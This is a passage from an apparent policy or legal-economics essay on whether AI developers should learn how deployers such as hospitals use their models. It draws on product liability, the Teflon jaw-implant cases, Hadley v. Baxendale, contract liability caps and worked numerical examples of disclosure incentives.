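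The economic model has one known activity with one known amount of harm, so its developer never has to find out how the customer uses the system. In the hospital example, a liable developer would invest according to the average loss across its 100 customers, about $4,000 each, rather than the hospital's $200,000. The results also assume that the developer has enough money to pay. Ramakrishnan describes a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release an AI model in two ways, one with a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion of damage and the other with a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Strict liability gives it no reason to prefer the safer way, because either disaster would bankrupt it. For the same reason, it would gain nothing from finding out which disaster it risked.

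### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Ignorance will probably protect developers less in Europe. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which counts AI systems as products, applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It imposes strict liability, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the developer was careless. A court judging whether a product is defective considers its reasonably foreseeable use, whether or not the developer foresaw that use.

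The directive lets a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the general state of scientific and technical knowledge. A developer that could have found the dosing error with an ordinary test cannot use this defence just because it never ran one. A component manufacturer can be liable alongside the company that makes the finished product, but has a defence if the defect came from the finished product's design or from that company's instructions.

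Three limits weaken the developer's reason to ask. First, the directive compensates only individuals, mainly for injury, damage to private property and loss of data, so an applicant unfairly rejected by the bank's hiring tool gets nothing under it. Second, its preamble says that information is not a product. The software that wrote a wrong instruction sheet clearly is a product, but a developer might argue that the sheet itself is only information. Third, courts can order a company to hand over relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. But the order covers only evidence the company has, so a developer that never asked has no answers to hand over.

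### Teflon in the jaw

American courts have already decided what a supplier owes when it knows that a customer is putting its material to a dangerous use. Charles Homsy, a chemical engineer in Houston, used DuPont's Teflon to make a porous material for implants. In the 1980s his company, Vitek, sold implants made with it to replace damaged discs in the jaw joint. Chewing broke the implants into fragments, and the body's reaction to the fragments destroyed bone in many patients' jaws. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont.

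DuPont could not claim ignorance, because Homsy had told the company about his plans in the 1960s. DuPont replied that it made Teflon for industry and had not tested the material for use in the body, and it pointed him to research that reported problems with Teflon implants. It kept selling him Teflon.

Several federal appeals courts, including the Eighth Circuit in *In re TMJ Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1996), ruled that knowing Vitek used Teflon in jaw implants was not enough to make DuPont responsible for that use. Teflon was safe for many purposes, DuPont had no part in designing the implant, and Vitek had the expertise to judge whether the material suited a jaw. The courts did not want to make suppliers become experts in every product their customers might build.

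In 1998 the American Law Institute included a similar rule in section 5 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. A component seller is liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm. Otherwise it is liable only if it "substantially participates" in integrating the component into the finished product, and that integration makes the product defective and causes the harm. According to the official comments, a seller does not substantially participate merely by giving technical advice about its component.

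DuPont won, but it spent far more on lawyers than it had earned from the few cents' worth of Teflon in each implant. In 1993 it told manufacturers that it would stop supplying its materials for permanent implants. Congress feared that manufacturers of pacemakers and artificial blood vessels would run out of materials, so it passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act in 1998. The act lets a supplier of raw materials or parts leave a lawsuit early unless it made or sold the implant or supplied something that did not meet the agreed specifications. A court can bring the supplier back after a judgment if the supplier's negligence helped cause the harm.

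An integrator's discharge software is like the implant, and the model is like the Teflon in it. If courts treat the model as a component, a developer could learn about the hospital without becoming liable for the integrator's mistakes. But its risk of liability would rise if it used that knowledge to help redesign the software to reduce dosing errors, because a court might call that substantial participation.

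An AI developer would find it harder to use DuPont's defence, for two reasons. Teflon in a jaw was sound material in the wrong place, but when a model writes "twice a day" instead of "once a day", the error is in the model's own output, and a court could find the component defective. DuPont also had no control over its Teflon after delivery, while a developer that runs its model for customers handles every request and can change the model at any time.

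### A duty to ask

Lawmakers could require developers to ask about high-stakes uses, or courts could treat asking as part of reasonable care. Ramakrishnan suggests laws that make a developer pay extra damages when it loses an injury case if it did not take reasonable steps to discover the harm, or did not hire independent investigators. In the hospital example, a quarter of good claims succeed and not asking costs $50,000. Increasing damages by half would raise that cost to $75,000, so asking and testing, at $60,000, would be cheaper. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would be enough for the most powerful models, and wants regulators or independent experts to check that developers investigate their risks.

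Polinsky and Shavell point out that if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should make them publish the results. They also show that such control is crude in practice. For example, American rules make bicycle manufacturers test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. A duty to ask customers about their uses would have a similar weakness, because it would produce answers only to the questions someone wrote down. A developer could meet a loosely written duty with a form like the one Anthropic uses on Amazon's Bedrock service, which nobody has to read before a customer gets access, and learn almost nothing. The developer would also need to ask only its direct customers, so hospitals that buy through an integrator would be asked only if the duty passed down the chain.

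### Protection for developers who ask

The opposite approach is to promise developers that asking will not count against them. American evidence law does something similar for repairs. If a shop fixes a broken step after a customer falls, the customer generally cannot use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent, because lawmakers did not want to discourage repairs.

Complete immunity for a developer that asks would go too far. It could spend $10,000 on asking, learn about the hospital and skip the $50,000 test, because no patient could sue it. Where the law requires actual knowledge for liability, it would not even ask, since it already pays no damages if it doesn't know.

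Lawmakers could instead protect a developer from liability only if it asks and then takes reasonable care over what it learns. Under strict liability, this would lower the developer's cost of asking and testing from $160,000 to $60,000 and strengthen its reason to do both. The hospital and its patients would bear the remaining $100,000 of losses, unless insurance or another defendant paid. Under a rule of actual knowledge, this protection would not be enough, because a developer that didn't ask would still owe nothing. Protection can work only together with a duty to ask, or with a rule that makes it expensive not to know.

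Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* comes close to combining them. Rane argues that developers are best able to foresee harm from their AI systems but currently have the least incentive to try. Under this proposal, courts would begin with presumptions against the developer, such as that AI behaves less predictably than a person. To rebut them, the developer would have to publish how the model behaves, show that independent testers had tried it on a representative sample of its actual uses, and have a process for reviewing new uses of a model that had already passed. This defence would reward developers for learning what their customers do, because they could not assemble a representative sample otherwise. A rare use such as the hospital's might still be missing from the sample, unless the testers deliberately looked for uses where a failure would do the most harm.

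Protecting the developer doesn't protect the hospital, whose answer can be evidence against it. If the hospital writes that a pharmacist checks only one sheet in ten, an injured patient's lawyer could obtain the form and read it to a jury. Even a developer that wants to know may therefore get full answers from careful customers and vague ones from careless customers, whose answers it needs most.

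## Can a limit on liability make deployers reveal their stakes?

A hospital that worries that its answers could be used against it in court needs something in return for giving them. Contract law already rewards one kind of disclosure. A customer that tells its supplier about an unusual possible loss before they make a deal can often recover that loss if the supplier breaks the contract, but usually can't if it kept quiet. Economists have studied when this rule leads customers to disclose such losses, and their reasoning also applies to deployers and developers.

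### The broken mill shaft

The rule comes from *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an 1854 decision of the English Court of Exchequer. The crankshaft of a steam engine at a Gloucester mill had broken, and the millers needed to send it to the engine's makers in Greenwich as a pattern for a new one. They paid carriers £2 4s. to take it. The carriers' office said that a shaft handed in before noon would arrive the next day, but the carriers neglected the delivery, and the new shaft came several days late. The millers sued for the profits they lost while the mill stood idle, and a jury awarded them £50.

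The judges ordered a new trial. Baron Alderson, who gave the court's opinion, held that a party that breaks a contract owes the losses that arise naturally from the breach. It owes other losses only if both parties could reasonably have had them in mind when they made the contract. A supplier therefore owes losses caused by a customer's unusual circumstances only if it knew about those circumstances. Alderson found that the carriers knew only that they were carrying a broken mill shaft and that their customers were the millers. For all the carriers knew, the millers had a spare shaft, or other machinery in the mill was broken too. He added that if the carriers had known more, the parties could have agreed on special terms for damages, and that it would be unjust to deprive them of that chance.

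According to the statement of facts printed with the judgment, the millers' servant told the carriers' clerk that the mill had stopped and that the shaft must go immediately. But Alderson wrote that the millers had never communicated the special circumstances, and he did not explain the discrepancy. In 1949 the English Court of Appeal called the printed statement misleading, because on those facts the millers should have won.

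Hospitals would face a similar question about what counts as telling a developer. If a nurse mentions dosing instructions in a support request, a court might not treat that as telling the company. The rule also depends on what the parties knew when they made the contract. If the wards start using an account that the marketing office opened a year earlier, even a full description of the wards' work may come too late unless the parties make a new agreement.

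American courts have widely adopted the rule. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* makes a party liable for unusual losses that it had "reason to know" about, but doesn't require it to investigate. Knowing that a customer is a hospital probably isn't enough to make a developer liable for such losses, since hospitals also use models to write newsletters.

### Default rules that make people speak

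The rule in *Hadley* is a default rule, meaning it applies unless the parties agree otherwise. The millers could have asked the carriers to accept liability for lost profits, and the carriers could have charged more or refused. Lawyers traditionally thought that a default rule should copy what most parties would have agreed on, since that saves the parties the trouble of writing it down.

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner challenged this view in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). They argued that lawmakers should sometimes choose a default rule that one party does not want, so that it has to reveal information to avoid the rule. They called this a penalty default, and other writers call it an information-forcing default. In American sales law, for example, a court will supply a reasonable price if a contract omits one, but generally not a missing quantity. Buyers and sellers can write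 down a quantity more easily than a court can work one out later, and they do so because the contract would otherwise be unenforceable.

On this reading, the rule in *Hadley* penalizes a miller who has no spare shaft and doesn't tell the carrier, because he bears the lost profits if the shaft is late. A miller with a spare loses nothing by staying silent. Once the carrier knows a shaft is urgent, it can take more care and charge for doing so. Alderson wrote about justice between the parties, so this reading describes what the rule may achieve rather than what the judges intended.

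Lucian Bebchuk and Steven Shavell formalized the idea in *Information and the Scope of Liability for Breach of Contract* (1991). In their model, sellers don't know how much each buyer would lose from a failure, but can take more care if they learn that a buyer would lose a lot. Buyers can tell them at a cost. Bebchuk and Shavell compared a rule that makes the seller pay for every loss with one that limits its liability to ordinary losses unless the buyer has disclosed that its losses would be higher.

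### Ninety advertising firms and ten hospitals

A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how a limit can work. A developer has 100 deployers. Ninety are advertising firms, which lose $1,000 if the model fails, and ten are hospitals, which lose $20,000. The chance of failure is 10 percent a year for everyone. The developer can lower one deployer's chance to 2 percent by taking extra care, such as testing the model on that deployer's work, which costs $600. Every failure is a breach of contract. Competition makes developers charge exactly what each deployer is expected to cost them. (The ordinary cost of running the model is the same for everyone and does not affect the results.)

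Extra care costs $600. It reduces an advertising firm's expected loss from $100 to $20, which saves only $80. It reduces a hospital's from $2,000 to $400, which saves $1,600, or $1,000 more than the care costs. In the best outcome, therefore, only the hospitals get extra care.

Suppose first that the developer has full liability, so it pays the whole loss whether or not the deployer disclosed anything. The developer cannot tell the deployers apart, and expects to pay a total of $9,000 a year to the 90 firms and $20,000 to the ten hospitals. It charges every deployer the average, $290. Taking extra care with all of them would cost $600 each and still leave an average of $58 each in expected payments, so it takes extra care with none. Extra care would have saved $1,000 a year at each hospital, after subtracting its cost, so the ten hospitals' missed savings total $10,000 a year.

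A hospital has no reason to disclose its high stakes. If it did, the developer would take extra care and charge it $1,000, with $600 for the care and $400 for the remaining risk. If it stays silent, it pays $290 and still gets full compensation if the model fails. The advertising firms also pay $290 but cost the developer only $100 each, so they cover part of the cost of serving the hospital. Economists call this pooling, because the developer can't tell high-stakes deployers from ordinary ones and offers them all the same terms.

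Now suppose that the law or the contract caps the developer's liability at $1,000 unless the deployer has disclosed higher stakes. An advertising firm pays $100 and is still fully covered. A hospital that doesn't disclose its stakes also pays $100, but if the model fails, the hospital must bear $19,000 of the loss itself, which adds $1,900 a year on average. Disclosing costs the hospital $1,000, and it also has to explain its use.

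| Rule and deployer | Price | Expected loss the deployer bears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, any deployer | $290 | $0 | $290 |
| Cap, advertising firm | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Cap, silent hospital | $100 | $1,900 | $2,000 |
| Cap, hospital that discloses | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000, plus the cost of disclosing |

A hospital therefore discloses its use if doing so costs less than $1,000. The developer then knows which ten customers need extra care, and the $10,000 loss shrinks to what the hospitals spend on disclosing. This is called separation, because the developer can tell deployers apart by their choices. An advertising firm would not pretend to be a hospital, because it would pay $1,000 for protection worth $100. Whether a developer can believe a statement that is free to make is a separate problem.

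The example depends on everyone having the same chance of failure. *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale* (Adler, 1999) shows that a high-stakes customer who is also more likely to suffer a loss may stay silent even when disclosure is free.

It also assumes that the hospital bears the whole $20,000, including any compensation it pays injured patients. Suppose instead that many patients never trace their injuries to the instruction sheet, so the hospital bears only $10,000. Its expected cost if it stays silent is then $1,000. If it discloses and the developer takes extra care, it pays $600 for the care and has an expected cost of $200 from the remaining risk. It therefore saves only $200 by disclosing, and will stay silent if disclosing costs more than that. If it bears less than $7,500, the extra care costs the hospital more than it saves, although the hospital and its patients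 together would still be $1,000 better off after paying for the care.

### When the cap does worse

The cap worked because hospitals were rare. With 40 hospitals and 60 advertising firms, a developer with full liability expects to pay $86,000 a year if it takes no extra care, or $860 for each deployer. If it takes extra care with everyone, it spends $600 on each deployer and expects to pay $172 in liability, a total of $772. It therefore takes extra care with everyone, and the hospitals are well protected without disclosing their stakes. The extra care is wasteful only for the advertising firms, where spending $600 reduces expected losses by $80. That wastes $520 on each firm and $31,200 in all. The developer switches to extra care for everyone once at least 35 of the 100 deployers are hospitals.

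A cap could remove that waste by making the 40 hospitals identify themselves. If they all disclose, the developer stops taking extra care with the 60 firms and saves the $31,200, which is $780 for each hospital. But a hospital will spend up to $1,000 on disclosing, because under the cap it would otherwise get no extra care and bear most of its loss. If disclosing costs between $780 and $1,000, the hospitals will disclose and together spend more than the developer saves. At $900 each, for example, they spend $36,000 and the developer saves $31,200.

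If disclosing costs more than $1,000, the hospitals don't disclose their stakes and the result is worse again. A developer whose liability is capped at $1,000 has no reason to take extra care with anyone, so 40 hospitals lose the extra care they would have had under full liability. The table shows the total cost of failures, care and disclosure for all 100 deployers.

| Cost of disclosing | Do hospitals disclose under the cap? | 10 hospitals: full liability | 10 hospitals: cap | 40 hospitals: full liability | 40 hospitals: cap |
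|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | Yes | $29,000 | $24,000 | $77,200 | $66,000 |
| $900 | Yes | $29,000 | $28,000 | $77,200 | $82,000 |
| $1,200 | No | $29,000 | $29,000 | $77,200 | $86,000 |

Adler points out that Bebchuk and Shavell had noticed both problems in their general model. Limited liability cannot be the best rule if nobody discloses their stakes under it, and it may not be the best rule even if people do. A hospital deciding whether to disclose considers only its own costs and ignores the possibility that a developer with full liability would have protected it even without the disclosure.

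### When ordinary deployers contract out

Full liability can also separate the two groups if the advertising firms offer to limit it. In the earlier market with ten hospitals, a developer with full liability charges everyone $290. An advertising firm could offer to give up any claim above $1,000. The firm would lose nothing, because its losses never exceed that amount, and the developer could lower its price to $100. The firm will make the offer if the paperwork costs less than the $190 it would save.

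As firms leave, hospitals make up more of the remaining group and its price rises toward $1,000, which gives the remaining firms an even stronger reason to leave. A hospital would not copy them, because it would then bear $1,900 of expected losses itself. The developer can therefore identify the hospitals by their choice to keep their full claims, without any hospital describing its work.

Too many firms may also contract out of full liability. Ninety waivers at $150 each cost $13,500, more than the $10,000 that the hospitals gain from extra care. If there are 40 hospitals, the advertising firms have even more reason to sign waivers, because full liability costs them $772 each and a waiver would save them $672.

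The default rule therefore determines who has to do the paperwork. If disclosing high stakes and signing a waiver each cost $50, a cap costs the ten hospitals that disclose $500 in total, while full liability costs the 90 firms that sign waivers $4,500. Both rules lead to the same care, so the cap is better. If hospitals were in the majority, full liability would be cheaper.

But disclosure is likely to cost a hospital more than an advertising firm. A hospital may need to consult pharmacists, managers and a lawyer before it can describe its use, while an advertising firm could tick a box when it signs up. If disclosure costs each hospital $500 and each firm $5, the cap costs the ten hospitals $5,000 in total, while full liability costs the ninety firms only $450. Full liability can therefore be less expensive when customers can disclose on an online sign-up page, even if most of them have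 low stakes. This works only if hospitals read the page. An employee who ticks the box without thinking gives up most of the hospital's claim and tells the developer that the hospital is an ordinary customer.

### Evidence from cake and pens

Few researchers have tested these models on real markets, and the legal scholar Eric Posner doubted that anyone could. He argued that nobody can measure how much buyers value a seller's performance, and that even with those values, lawmakers would struggle to combine them with the other relevant factors, such as the cost of contracting.

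*Empirically Assessing Hadley v. Baxendale* (Geis 2005) uses simulations to compare the *Hadley* rule with full liability. Geis took marketing researchers' data on what people would pay for a can of Coca-Cola, a piece of pound cake and an ergonomic pen, and estimated how these values were spread among buyers. He then simulated many random combinations of buyers and circumstances. The *Hadley* rule was more efficient in all three markets.

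This is weak evidence about AI. Geis took the spread of values from real buyers but had to assume other parts of the calculation, and a late cake delivery rarely causes large losses. The conditions on his result are more useful. Full liability does better if high-value buyers are much more likely to suffer unusual losses, or if contracting around the rule costs them far more than it costs low-value buyers. It also does better if low-value buyers receive most of the benefit when sellers can tell customers apart. That happens in the example with 40 hospitals, where the advertising firms stop paying for care they do not need.

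Geis also assumed perfect competition, and warned that his results might change if sellers had market power. Only a few companies sell the most capable AI models, so a developer that learns how much a hospital depends on its model might charge the hospital more than the extra precautions cost.

The most important unknown is how potential losses are distributed among deployers. *Hadley* works best if many customers have little to lose and a few have a great deal. That probably describes the customers of a general-purpose model, but nobody has published figures on how much each deployer stands to lose. A developer that sells mainly to hospitals through integrators may have a very different mix from one whose customers are mostly small marketing firms.

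### What AI contracts do

Developers have replaced the *Hadley* rule with terms of their own. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern business customers' use of its API and take effect no later than when the customer first accepts them online. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes the liability clause. With exceptions listed elsewhere in the terms, neither side owes the other consequential or indirect damages, including lost profits, revenue or data. Each side's remaining liability is limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

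OpenAI's business terms similarly exclude consequential damages for both sides (ConductAtlas, 2026). A customer can recover at most what it paid OpenAI in the past twelve months, according to ConductAtlas' automated summary of the terms.

These caps do not rise when a customer declares a high-stakes use, because they depend on what the customer paid. Suppose a hospital spends $1,000 a year generating instruction sheets, and an advertising firm spends $30,000 generating large numbers of slogans and product descriptions. The hospital's cap is $1,000 and the firm's is $30,000, even though the hospital could lose 20 times as much from a failure.

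Excluding consequential damages matters even more. This term often means the unusual losses that a customer can recover under *Hadley* only if the supplier knew about them. A contract that excludes these losses regardless of what the supplier knew removes the reward for disclosure. Under such a contract, the Gloucester millers could have told the carrier that their mill was idle and still recovered nothing for their lost profits.

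In the example, a hospital facing a fixed cap of $1,000 is better off not disclosing its stakes. If it discloses, the developer still risks only $1,000. The developer takes no extra care, because that would cost it $600 and save it only $80. The hospital's total cost is still $2,000, plus whatever it spent on disclosing.

The hospital could instead pay the developer for the extra care. For $600, the developer might agree to test the model on the hospital's own instruction sheets, and the hospital's total would fall to $1,000, just as under a cap that rises. But a developer that took the money and skipped the test would save $600 and add only $80 to its expected liability, so the hospital would need to see the test results or have its own experts watch the test. With full liability, the hospital would not need to check, because skipping the test would cost the developer $1,600 in expected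 damages.

### Why developers do not offer a higher cap

Without any change in the law, competing developers could offer a cheap account with a low cap and a more expensive one with extra care and a high cap. In the example, each hospital would choose the expensive account and each advertising firm the cheap one. Large customers can negotiate their own terms, and some private contracts may contain higher caps for particular uses, but public evidence suggests that few do. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) reports that terms specific to AI were rare in more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023.

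Developers accept extra liability for some risks. Under its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI protects API customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone else's intellectual property, unless the customer knew or should have known of the infringement. The developer knows far more than its customers about how it trained the model, and it can offer the same protection to an advertising firm and a hospital without asking either of them anything.

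Medication errors are harder to cover because the developer would have to know how often the model gets a dose wrong and how often the hospital's pharmacists catch the mistake. The hospital wouldn't reveal either rate by saying that it has a lot to lose. The first developer to offer a high cap might also attract the hospitals with the weakest checks, because they would gain the most from it.

Failures may also happen all at once. A carrier that loses one shaft will probably deliver the next one on time, but a faulty new version of a model could write wrong instructions at all ten hospitals on the same day. The developer would have collected $4,000 from them to cover the remaining risk and would owe $200,000. To survive, it would need large reserves or an insurer, and would have to charge the hospitals for the expense. If that charge exceeded $1,000 a year for each hospital, a hospital would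 do better to choose the cheap account and bear its own losses.

The cap also does not bind patients, and the hospital's description of its use could help them prove that the developer was negligent. A developer that offers a higher cap would owe the hospital more and might face more claims from patients, in return for a price that only covers its costs. It can avoid both by keeping the cap fixed.

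A variable cap is also awkward because of how customers buy access. OpenAI's services agreement lets a customer's affiliated companies use the same account, under one organisational ID. A hospital group's marketing office and its wards could therefore share an account, and raising the cap for the whole account would also raise it for the newsletters. Developers would have to attach the higher cap to a particular use and be able to tell which requests belonged to it. To do that, they would need the hospital to keep its clinical work in a separate workspace and tell them when that work changed.

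## When does a deployer stay silent because disclosure is costly?

Suppose a developer did offer a higher cap to any customer that declared high stakes. In the example with 90 advertising firms and ten hospitals, each hospital would save $1,000 a year by disclosing, before counting the costs of disclosure. Its staff and lawyers would spend hours on the answers that they could have spent on other work. The developer may also raise its price or refuse the service, and patients may quote the answers in court. Some of these costs only move money from the hospital to someone else, but they can still keep the hospital quiet. The developer then does not take the extra care that would have been worth $1,000 a year.

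### A confession that raises the price

The example assumed that every failure costs an advertising firm $1,000, but in practice a failure often costs nothing because someone spots the bad slogan before it runs. Adler based his criticism of the *Hadley* theory on this uncertainty about whether a failure will cause any loss. A miller, for example, may lose no profits from a late delivery if a mechanic repairs the mill while the shaft is in transit. Customers therefore differ in how likely they are to lose anything, as well as in how much they could lose.

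Adler imagines a carrier with two kinds of customer. If the carrier loses a package, a low-value customer has a 60 percent chance of losing $100 in profits, and a high-value customer, who cannot easily find a replacement, has a 90 percent chance of losing $200. The carrier owes at most $100 for lost profits unless the customer has declared a larger potential loss. For each lost package, the carrier therefore expects to pay $60 to a low-value customer, $90 to a high-value customer who stayed silent and $180 to one who declared the $200.

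If nine customers in ten are low-value (a proportion added here for illustration), the carrier expects to pay silent customers an average of $63 per lost package, and sets its price accordingly. A high-value customer would willingly pay for the second $100 of cover and the better care that comes with it. But asking for it reveals that she is also more likely to claim the first $100, so the price of the first $100 of cover rises from $63 to $90. Adler says the carrier will treat her request as "a type of confession". If she stays silent, the low-value customers keep paying part of her costs. Even after a loss, the carrier won't learn that she is high-value, because she can claim $100 and not mention the rest.

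The same thing happens to the hospitals if an advertising firm loses $1,000 in only one failure in ten. With a 10 percent chance of failure, each firm costs the developer $10 a year. A silent hospital still costs it $100, because every hospital failure uses up the whole $1,000 cap. The average over 90 firms and ten hospitals is $19, so the developer charges every silent customer that amount. A silent hospital also bears $1,900 of expected losses above the cap, for a total of $1,919. A hospital that discloses still bears $1,000, not counting the cost of disclosure itself, so the most it will spend on disclosure falls from $1,000 to $919. If disclosure costs $950, the hospital now stays silent, although disclosing would have left everyone together $50 better off.

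That is a small loss, because the hospital has so much at stake above the cap. The subsidy matters more to a deployer with moderate stakes. Suppose each of the ten hospitals would lose $8,000 from a failure instead of $20,000. Extra care would cost $600 and save $640, so it is barely worthwhile. A silent hospital pays $19 and bears $700, a total of $719, while one that discloses pays $760. A hospital would therefore stay silent even if disclosure were free. The subsidy is worth $81 to each hospital, so it can prevent only disclosures that would have gained society less than $81.

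Adler also shows that the outcome can be hard to predict. As hospitals disclose, fewer remain in the silent group, so its price falls toward $10 and silence becomes more attractive to the rest. If disclosure costs $915 in the version with $20,000 losses, about half the hospitals will disclose, but the model doesn't determine which half. This would make it hard for a developer to set prices or a lawmaker to choose a rule.

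Ayres and Gertner replied in the same volume of the *Stanford Law Review*, as did Bebchuk and Shavell. According to Adler's *Hadley reprise*, both pairs accepted that high-stakes customers may stay silent under a cap even when their suppliers compete, but stressed that this is neither inevitable nor necessarily common. Adler agreed "emphatically", and said he had meant to show only that choosing the right rule is harder than earlier work suggested. How often the problem arises remained in dispute, and theory alone cannot settle it.

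Geis used a simulated market for pens to test when the *Hadley* rule does better than full liability. It did better in 92.6 percent of runs when all buyers had similar chances of suffering a loss, unrelated to their stakes. That fell to 59 percent when the chances varied widely, and to 13.8 percent when they also rose with the stakes. A wrong dose is probably likelier to hurt someone than a bad slogan, which would put AI closer to the last case. But a hospital whose pharmacists catch nearly every error may be cheaper to cover than the average customer, in which case it would gain from saying so.

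When a hospital discloses, it loses its $81 subsidy and the advertising firms together save the same amount, so the higher price is only a private cost. The overall loss is the care that hospitals forgo to keep the subsidy. Adler proposes paying every silent customer a fixed sum after a failure, equal to an ordinary customer's average loss ($100 in the example), whatever that customer actually lost. A silent hospital would then cost no more to serve than an advertising firm, and disclosing would again be worth $1,000 to the hospital. But the few firms that do lose $1,000 would get only $100, and the many that lose nothing would have a reason to complain about trivial failures. A lower cap would also shrink the subsidy, but it would protect ordinary customers less.

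### A developer that can charge what the answer is worth

All these figures assume that competition keeps the developer's price down to its costs, but a seller with few rivals can charge each customer according to what that customer will pay. Johnston argued in *Strategic Bargaining and the Economic Theory of Contract Default Rules* (1990) that this makes the standard reading of *Hadley* implausible. That reading assumes that a buyer who values the deal highly will say so, but a buyer who is haggling tries to convince the seller that the deal is worth little to it.

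Suppose the model saves the hospital $5,000 a year in staff time. In the original example, an ordinary account costs $100 and the hospital bears $1,900 of expected losses, so it nets $3,000 if it stays silent. If it discloses to one of several competing developers, it pays $1,000 and nets $4,000. But if only one developer's model can do the job, that developer can respond to the disclosure by withdrawing the ordinary account and asking for almost $5,000. The hospital would keep almost nothing, so it stays silent even if disclosure is free.

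An advertising firm has the opposite incentive. It will readily disclose that it has little at stake and won't pay a high price, and the developer has reason to listen because it could otherwise lose the sale. Johnston therefore favours making suppliers broadly liable by default, so that the customers who need to disclose their stakes are those with little at stake, who want to do so.

He also finds an obstacle on the seller's side, since a supplier that wants to sell extra protection has to persuade customers that failures are fairly likely, while still convincing them that failures are rare enough to buy the product at all. If a developer's salesperson explains why dosing instructions need $600 of special testing, the hospital may wonder whether it should use the model for them at all.

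Johnston searched hundreds of reported American cases about consequential losses, spanning some 120 years, and found almost none in which a buyer claimed to have warned the supplier of unusually large losses. In one exception, a customer said it had told a shipping company exactly what a failed delivery would cause. The company had answered that it could not guarantee delivery at a particular time or place, and the court treated that answer as a refusal to accept the risk. A developer might escape liability in the same way by answering a hospital's description of its use with a standard disclaimer, and it would still have all the information it wanted.

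The missing cases are weak evidence, as Johnston admits. Courts have applied the *Hadley* rule generously, so many buyers could recover foreseeable losses without having warned the seller. Buyers who gave warnings may also have received better service and had no reason to sue.

In 1992 Ayres and Gertner extended Johnston's analysis of suppliers with market power and identified six legal regimes, each best for some combination of contracting costs. Adler cites their conclusion that lawmakers may have little chance of identifying the best rule for real markets. But Ayres (2003), in *Valuing Modern Contract Scholarship*, defends such models against Eric Posner's complaint that they yield no usable advice. He argues that a lawmaker can often tell which problem matters most in a particular setting. For AI, the lawmaker would need to find out whether a hospital could realistically switch to another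 developer.

A price rise of this kind is a private cost to the hospital, since the developer gains what the hospital loses. Silence also causes a loss that nobody gains from, because the hospital never gets the extra care. A second such loss arises when a developer offers both cheap and expensive accounts. Johnston shows that a seller with market power will deliberately make the cheap contract worse, so that customers with a lot at stake don't choose it. An advertising firm could lose useful protection only because the developer wants hospitals to avoid the cheap account.

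Competition is the most direct remedy. Without it, a developer could publish one price for extra care and charge it to any customer that asks, or promise in the contract not to use customers' answers to set prices. A rule that let the hospital keep its ordinary account after disclosing would also limit the damage. The developer could then charge at most $2,000 for the better account, because keeping the ordinary account costs the hospital no more than that.

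The hospital could also buy insurance from someone else. Johnston mentions a customer moving household goods who accepted the carrier's low limit and bought extra cover from Lloyd's of London. Because insurers compete, they cannot exploit what the hospital tells them as a lone developer could. But the hospital then has less reason to tell the developer, and the insurer would pay for a wrong dose without having tested the model on blood thinners.

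### When other people bear the loss

A cap gives the hospital less reason to disclose when patients bear part of the harm. Suppose the hospital bears only a share of the $19,000 of loss above the cap, and patients bear the rest. Suppose also that a developer that knows about the use still charges $1,000 because it expects to pay for the whole $20,000. It might expect this because patients can now show that it knew.

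| Share of the loss above the cap that the hospital bears | Its yearly cost if silent | Its yearly cost if it discloses | Most it will spend on disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 75 percent | $1,525 | $1,000 | $525 |
| 50 percent | $1,050 | $1,000 | $50 |
| 25 percent | $575 | $1,000 | Nothing |

Even when disclosure is free, the hospital discloses only if its share is above about 47 percent. If disclosure costs $500, the share must be above about 74 percent. If patients went uncompensated even after the developer knew, the developer would charge less, and the threshold for free disclosure would fall to about 34 percent. But if only a quarter of patients with good claims win them, as in the earlier example on negligence, the hospital stays silent either way.

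A hospital that bears a quarter of the loss saves $425 a year by staying silent, while its patients lose $1,425. The bank with the hiring tool has even less reason to disclose, because an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects loses a job, but the bank may never notice that it has lost a good employee.

Changing the contract's default rule can't solve this, because the developer and the hospital may both be content with a contract that leaves the patient worse off. Ayres notes that scholars have long agreed that rules parties cannot contract out of can be justified to protect people inside or outside the contract. Patients are usually outside it. The law could make the hospital pay for more of their losses, for example by making claims easier to win, so that the hospital has its own reason to seek extra care. The law could also require disclosure regardless of the contract.

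Making the deployer liable works only if it can pay the damages. Suppose a small clinic in the hospital's position has only $5,000. It can lose at most that amount if a failure injures a patient, so silence costs it $600, made up of $100 for the account and $500 in expected losses, while disclosure costs $1,000. The clinic stays silent however large the damages a court might award, and an injured patient goes without most of the compensation.

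Adler studied a similar problem through a case in which Volkswagen ended its contract with Empire, a dealer that was also selling Fords. The contract did not say whether Empire could sell other brands, and the court sided with Volkswagen. Adler supposes that financially weak dealers value the right to sell other brands because it helps them survive a bad year. A rule against selling them might then lead weak dealers to identify themselves by asking for an exception. But a manufacturer that lends to its dealers would charge a higher rate to any dealer that asked, so a weak dealer may accept the rule and keep quiet. Adler calls the example speculative and says it is hard to think of contract terms, other than damages, that would reliably sort customers this way.

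A clinic short of money could likewise avoid any special account that required a financial check. Compulsory insurance would help, because the clinic would pay for some of the risk through its premium. But a developer would struggle to require insurance, because it would first have to know about the use. A body that already licenses clinics could require it of all of them.

### Refusal, secrets and evidence

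A developer may refuse to serve a customer that discloses its use. If the hospital gains $3,000 by staying silent, $4,000 by disclosing and being served, and nothing if the developer refuses, then a 25 percent chance of refusal cancels the extra gain from disclosing. The Pentagon put a much higher value on not having to ask. It was willing to lose Anthropic as a supplier rather than accept limits on lawful uses.

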